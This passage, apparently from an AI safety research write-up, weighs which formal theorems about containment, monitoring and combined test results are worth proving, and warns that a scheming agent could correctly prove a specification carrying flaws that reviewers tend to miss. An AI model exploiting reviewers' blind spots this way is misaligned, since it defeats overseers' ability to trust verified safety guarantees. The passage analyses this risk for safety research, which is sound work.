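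| Combining results | The risk is below a given limit if the tests are related as assumed | Whether the tests are related in that way |

The theorems about containment and monitoring state safety properties of ordinary software, like those of the guard, and today's proving agents could plausibly prove them for a small system. They would be worth having because they hold whether or not the agent is scheming. The theorem about combining results is probably the easiest to prove and the least useful, because nearly all of the doubt is about whether its assumption is true.

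Bowkis and colleagues count proving a mathematical result as crisp, which is right once someone has chosen the statement to prove. Choosing that statement is often fuzzy and hard to supervise. In the experiments with robot rules and Python conditions, people confidently approved many faulty specifications. Training an agent to write statements that reviewers approve would create the same pressure as training one to write persuasive research. The agent could correctly prove a statement that has the kind of flaw reviewers tend to miss.
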